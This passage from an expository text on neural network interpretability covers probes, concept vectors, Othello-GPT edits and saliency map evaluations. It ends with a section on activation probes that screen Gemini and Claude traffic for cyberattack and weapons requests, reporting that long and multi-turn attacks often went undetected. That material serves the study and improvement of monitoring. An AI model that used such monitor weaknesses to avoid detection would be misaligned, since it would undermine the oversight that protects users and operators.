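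The swaps are good evidence that this BERT uses the relations, at least on some of the examples, but weak evidence that language models develop such structure unaided. The training data included labelled pairs of phrases as well as whole sentences, so the researchers taught the network many of the relations they later looked for. Training without the labelled phrases lowered its accuracy on new examples from 88.5% to 54.5%.

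Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, point out that the accuracy of swaps depends only on the final output, so it doesn't directly check that the activations match the proposed algorithm at each step. They propose checking this by translating the activations into the algorithm's values, much as a probe does, and comparing the results with the algorithm's actual values after every step. They also require tests in which activations built from the algorithm's values replace the network's own.

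Errors can accumulate across the steps of an explanation, so checking each step separately isn't enough. If each of ten steps matches the network 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten will match only about 60% of the time. On this view, probes and interventions test different parts of the same claim, and an explanation of a network's computation has to pass both kinds of test.

### Differentiating the network along a probe's direction

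When researchers combine a probe with a gradient, the meaning of the result depends on which output they differentiate. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, differentiated the network's output. To measure how much stripes matter to the class "zebra", they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the network on images of striped things and on random images, and recorded the activations of one layer.
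2. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction at right angles to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the *concept activation vector* v.
3. For each zebra image, they computed the gradient of the network's raw "zebra" score with respect to the layer's activations, and took its dot product with v. This is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move in the "striped" direction.
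4. They reported the share of zebra images for which this rate is positive.

The probe supplies only the direction, and the explanation of the network comes from the gradient. Combining them ties the gradient to a named property, which it otherwise lacks, and connects the probe to the network's output. In widely used image classifiers, the method linked red to fire engines, stripes to zebras and the concept "female" to aprons.

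The combined method has the same weaknesses as the gradient. In the toy network, every input with output 1 has h1 = 1, where the slope is zero. The direction for x1 therefore gets a score of 0 for that class, the same as the direction for x2, although x1 alone determines the output. The method also relies on raw class scores, and Srinivas and Fleuret showed that the gradients of these scores can be arbitrary.

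Counting only the signs can mislead too. Suppose the rate is 0.01 for 90 zebra images and −5 for the other 10. The reported score is 90%, but the average rate is −0.49. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version of the method that uses the average rate instead.

Even a meaningless set of images produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time, and kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 50%. This removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for zebras in one layer. With 500 repetitions, however, even a small difference can be statistically significant. For example, an average of 53% would pass if the scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

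A consistent direction may still represent something other than its label. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, perhaps because of the suits in the photographs of CEOs. A high score for "CEO" could then reflect sensitivity to suits.

They also tested the method on networks trained on images with captions written on them, which were always correct for some networks and often wrong for others. To estimate how much each network relied on the picture, they measured its accuracy on images without captions. The concept scores followed this estimate closely. For taxis, the picture mattered more than the caption in every network. For cucumbers, the picture mattered more as the captions became less reliable.

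This is encouraging, but accuracy without captions shows what a network can do with the picture alone, and the network may still rely on the caption when there is one. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers used images of each class to define its picture concept. A direction that separates taxis from other images is likely to raise the "taxi" score in any network that recognises taxis.

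Concept scores can help explain a network's errors. In a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, aneurysms scored high for grade 1, although doctors associate them with more severe disease. The network often mistook grade 1 cases for grade 2. The score fits these errors, but the researchers didn't test whether making the network less sensitive to aneurysms would correct them.

### Differentiating the probe

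Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, differentiated the probe instead. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence and trained a probe on the average. They then scored each token i by

(∂p/∂h̄) · hᵢ

where hᵢ is the token's vector, h̄ is the average, and p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The formula includes no output of BERT's, and the layers above the one they probed play no part in it. The scores therefore show which tokens the probe depends on, and they can't show what BERT uses.

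When a probe predicted whether a sentence's object was singular or plural, the most important tokens included "a", "an" and the ending "s". For tense, they included the endings "ed" and "s". BERT uses the same token for the "s" in plural nouns and present-tense verbs, but in the higher layers the vectors for the two uses formed separate groups. When the researchers swapped two neighbouring words and had a probe detect the error, the swapped words gained importance. When they reversed two clauses, "and" and "but" had some of the highest importance scores.

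For the reversed clauses, they also compared each token's vector before and after the change, which requires no probe. The vectors for "and" and "but" changed much more than those of other words. This is better evidence that BERT itself marks the change at those positions, though it doesn't show that BERT's predictions depend on this marking.

As a control, Mohebbi and colleagues retrained the probes on a tenth of the data. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.60 to 0.84 on average, depending on the task. They conclude that the probe can't be playing a major role, but the control shows only that the scores are fairly stable. Two probes trained on the same activations can produce similar scores from a signal that BERT doesn't use, and might do so even if BERT's weights were random.

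### Othello-GPT

A probe's gradient can also guide edits to a network's activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with Othello-GPT, a small language model they trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers didn't give the model the rules or show it a board, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

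Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their 27% error rate on an untrained network. An MLP probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. They concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

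The failure of the earlier linear probes reflected the choice of labels as well as the model. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, just as a XOR b depends on a and b, so a linear probe can't compute it from the two separately.

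To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues chose a square and changed the activations step by step, following the gradient of the probe's error, until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated the edit in each later layer, then compared the model's top predictions for the next move with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both missing legal moves and illegal predictions as errors, the average was 0.12 per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce.

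This is strong evidence that the network uses the representation, because general damage would be very unlikely to produce the correct legal moves for a different board. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a linear probe's direction to the activations. Changing a disc's owner this way led to 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc led to 0.02.

The model may not rely only on its internal representation of the board to find legal moves. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model may also use shortcuts when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors.

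In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and call this considerably stronger evidence than earlier work provided. Their result makes the finding more general, but this kind of matching tests whether the board can be extracted from a model, while the edits show that Othello-GPT uses it.

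Li and colleagues also turned their edits into *latent saliency maps*. For each square, they used the probe's gradient to edit the activations so that the disc there changed, then recorded how much the model's probability for a chosen move fell. Concept activation vectors estimate the effect of a very small change. Because these maps use a change large enough to alter the disc, they can show an effect even when the output's slope is flat at the original activations.

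In the model trained on random legal games, the squares with high scores were almost always those that made the move legal. In a version trained on championship games, many other squares also scored high, which makes sense if that model had learned some strategy.

The maps miss some of the discs that help make a move legal. If a move traps several discs in a row, only the disc next to the new one gets a high score, because changing a disc farther along still leaves a shorter line of trapped discs and the move remains legal. If a move traps discs in two directions, neither line gets a high score, because the move remains legal when only one line is changed.

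## Evidence from users and deployed detectors

People who don't research neural networks also use saliency maps and probes. A doctor may want to know whether to trust a classifier, and a company may need to find a few harmful requests among millions of ordinary ones. How useful a method is to them depends only partly on whether it describes the network correctly.

### Whether maps help people predict a network

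If a saliency map explains why a network gave its answer, people who see such maps should get better at predicting the network's answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a network that answers questions about pictures. Leavitt and Morcos report that highlighting the important parts of the picture, the important words of the question, or both did not improve people's predictions.

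*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that saliency maps slightly improved people's predictions of an image classifier's output. The study asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether the classifier would report a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs, and paid them 50p for each correct prediction. Alongside each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images and the classifier's result for each. The classifier had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three and wrongly reported it in three. Half the participants also saw a saliency map for every training image, but not for the new photographs. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the layers by fixed rules.

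Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one correct answer over 14 photographs. Having maps explained about 6% of the variation in people's scores. Participants with maps still scored below the 71% they would have reached by answering "yes" every time, because the network's output included the animal for 10 of the 14 photographs. In a separate comparison, showing the network's class scores had no significant benefit.

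Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they predicted correctly 79.4% of the time when the network found an animal that was there, 46.9% when it reported one that wasn't, and 36.7% when it missed one. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. When the network missed an animal, participants' accuracy was 43.8% with maps, and the other averages imply about 30% without them, so most of the maps' benefit seems to come from these photographs. But there were only four such photographs, and Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design can't support conclusions about each type of result.

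The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to. With maps, 83.9% of these were things a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% without. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. Contrast and lighting belong to the whole image, so a map can't highlight them and may draw attention away from them even when they affect the result.

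Trust is an even weaker sign that an explanation is correct. Alqaraawi and colleagues review an experiment by Lai and Tan on a classifier of deceptive reviews, in which highlighted words increased people's trust even when the words were chosen at random. They also review one by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which maps reduced trust in a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Trust should fall in that case, but the same people judged the same predictions before and after seeing the maps, and there was no comparison group that saw none.

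### How the test changes a medical map's score

A doctor who sees a lesion highlighted on a scan's saliency map may assume that the network relied on it. Researchers often check such maps with a deletion test, in which they remove the highest-scoring parts of the image first and record how quickly the network's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows with breast MRI scans that the result depends on what replaces the removed parts.

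The researchers trained a network to classify scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion, using 1,022 scans of single breasts, and kept 116 for testing. The network divides each slice of a scan into patches and combines them through attention. For the deletion test, the researchers removed patches in steps of 5% and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence. A lower area means that confidence fell faster, so the map was better at identifying patches that matter.

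They removed patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white (both with values outside the range of any test scan), filling them with the scan's own darkest value, and blocking the network's attention to them, which excluded them from the computation.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
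| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

(HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations by gradients position by position, without averaging the gradients first. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers with gradients.)

HiResCAM's maps do no better than a random order when patches are blacked out, but they do clearly better when attention is blocked instead. The maps and the network are the same in both tests. The results probably differ because black patches are so unlike anything in the training scans that they reduce the network's confidence wherever they appear, which hides the difference between important and unimportant patches. Poolpol and colleagues therefore prefer blocking attention.

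They also emphasise that Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout switch order depending on the replacement. This is much weaker evidence of the problem than the comparison with random removal, because the two methods never differ by more than 0.010 and their confidence intervals overlap in every column.

Whether a map is specific to one class matters as much as the replacement. Grad-CAM makes a map for one chosen class, whereas a map of raw attention weights is the same for every class. With attention blocked, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 and the last layer's attention weights score 0.407 (lower is better). But when Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, ignoring the signs of the gradients, it scored 0.475, worse than the attention weights. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from being computed for a specific class.

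In the malignant case shown, every class-specific map highlighted the lesion, although the methods' average scores differed widely. Whether a map looks plausible is therefore as weak a test for these scans as it is for ordinary photographs. A faithful map could even look wrong if the network relied on something irrelevant. This network classified only 57% of test scans correctly, so the methods may rank differently on more accurate networks.

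### Probes that screen requests to Gemini

A company can monitor its language model for misuse by having a second model read every conversation, but this can double the cost if the two models are equally capable. A probe costs far less because it reuses activations the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed probes now running in Gemini, Google's language model.

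The simplest probe multiplies each token's activation vector by the same weights and averages the results over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the request. Kramár and colleagues trained this and other probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only short prompts and conversations for most of them. They then tested the probes on several kinds of new input, including prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code. These are some of the results, with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a classifier for comparison:

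| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, short harmless security questions | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
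| Best average within any ten tokens | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

(An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens to give more weight.)

The linear probe catches 86% of short attacks and less than 1% of long ones. The rate drops because the probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that score +10 each, and the other 899,900 tokens score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful request.

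Taking the highest score in the prompt avoids this, but then any single token can cause a false alarm. If each token in a harmless 900,000-token prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the prompt would have a 59% chance of being flagged. One probe of this type flagged 82% of the long ordinary prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a short request still stands out but one stray token matters less.

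Training on long prompts also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost. The attention probe's misses fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, so Gemini's activations did contain the information the probe needed. Attacks that developed over several turns of conversation remained difficult. The selected probe missed 26% of them, although its training data included such conversations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

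Failures like these may not show up in a single summary score. Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates into a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The linear probe's weighted error is only 6.2%, even though it misses nearly every long attack.

### What happens when the behaviour is rare

False alarms get so much weight because most traffic is harmless. Suppose a detector catches 99% of cases of some behaviour and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, and the behaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, there are 100 real cases and 99,900 others:

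true alarms: 99% of 100 = 99

false alarms: 1% of 99,900 = 999

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. Catching all 100 cases would barely change that share. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would leave about 50 false alarms, so about two thirds of all alarms would be real.

How often the behaviour occurs matters just as much. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of the selected Gemini probe's alarms would be real, based on its error rates for short attacks and short ordinary prompts. The share would be lower if attacks were rarer.

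A second classifier that uses more compute can check the alarms, and it would have to run on only 1,098 of the 100,000 inputs. If it also had a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would confirm 98 of the 99 true alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones. About 91% of the remaining alarms would then be real. In practice, the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

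Kramár and colleagues use a probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and send the rest to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 8% of the prompts, the combined error was lower than for either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the uncertainty is large enough that this ranking might change. A probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier.

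Anthropic divides the work differently. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic for harmful cyber use. Anything it flags goes to a language model trained as a classifier, which decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account. The probe can therefore have a fairly high false alarm rate without blocking many harmless users, but the classifier can't catch harmful use that the probe misses, because it receives only what the probe flags.

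Whether a flag is a false alarm also depends on the company's rules. Anthropic's safeguards for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, blocked it from looking for vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic allows Claude Opus 5 to do this. A probe that correctly flagged such a request under the old rules would be raising a false alarm under the new ones, even if the activations were identical.

Anthropic modelled this design on its earlier work against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes that system. A linear probe screens every exchange, and a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model, judges the exchanges that the first stage flags. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, against 0.38% for its predecessor, so at most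 0.05% of exchanges were false alarms. The flag rate doesn't show how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

The system needed less than a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that read everything, and an eighth of what a two-stage system without probes needed. That two-stage system's first stage was a language model that used about a third as much computation per input as the second stage, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. The first stage therefore accounted for 77% of the computation. Replacing it with a probe, which needs almost no computation, would reduce the total by a factor of about four, so other changes must explain the rest of the eightfold saving. Cunningham and colleagues also found that probes and separate classifiers worked better together than alone, which suggests that they make partly different mistakes.

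### Why a good detector is not an explanation

To certify a detector, a company has to show that the detector predicts accurately on new inputs like those it will be used on, but does not have to intervene on the model. In the toy network, h2 detects x2 perfectly even though the output never depends on it. Similarly, a probe that had learned only the layout of a task could be a useful detector as long as the layout remained correlated with the property it was meant to detect.

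In the Gemini results, the selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions but only 0.7% of short ordinary prompts. It may therefore respond partly to the subject of hacking, but not only to that, since it did not flag 93% of the security questions. These error rates measure how useful the probe is on those inputs, even though they don't settle what it detects.

A probe's accuracy on its training examples does not establish that it works as a detector or that a claim about the model is true. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) trained linear probes to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 similar but harmless ones, then tested them on the same 48 prompts. With 4,096 activations per prompt in a model such as Qwen3-8B, a linear probe can memorise 48 labels. As a check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on unrelated pairs of topics, such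 as food and technology. If those probes do equally well, the political probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model encodes political sensitivity in particular.

Evidence that a model uses a unit also does not guarantee that the unit will make a good detector. Suppose a model carries out a harmful request whenever unit A or unit B is active, and each unit responds to a different half of such requests. Setting A to zero stops the model from carrying out the requests in A's half, which correctly shows that the model uses A. But a detector that reads only A misses the other half. It will also raise false alarms if A is active on many harmless requests, for which later layers ignore it.

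Knowing the mechanism would help more if the model needed the component to produce the behaviour. A detector that reads the component could then work even on unfamiliar inputs, provided the component differed when the behaviour was absent. But it is hard to establish that the model needs the component, because backup mechanisms can operate on only some inputs.
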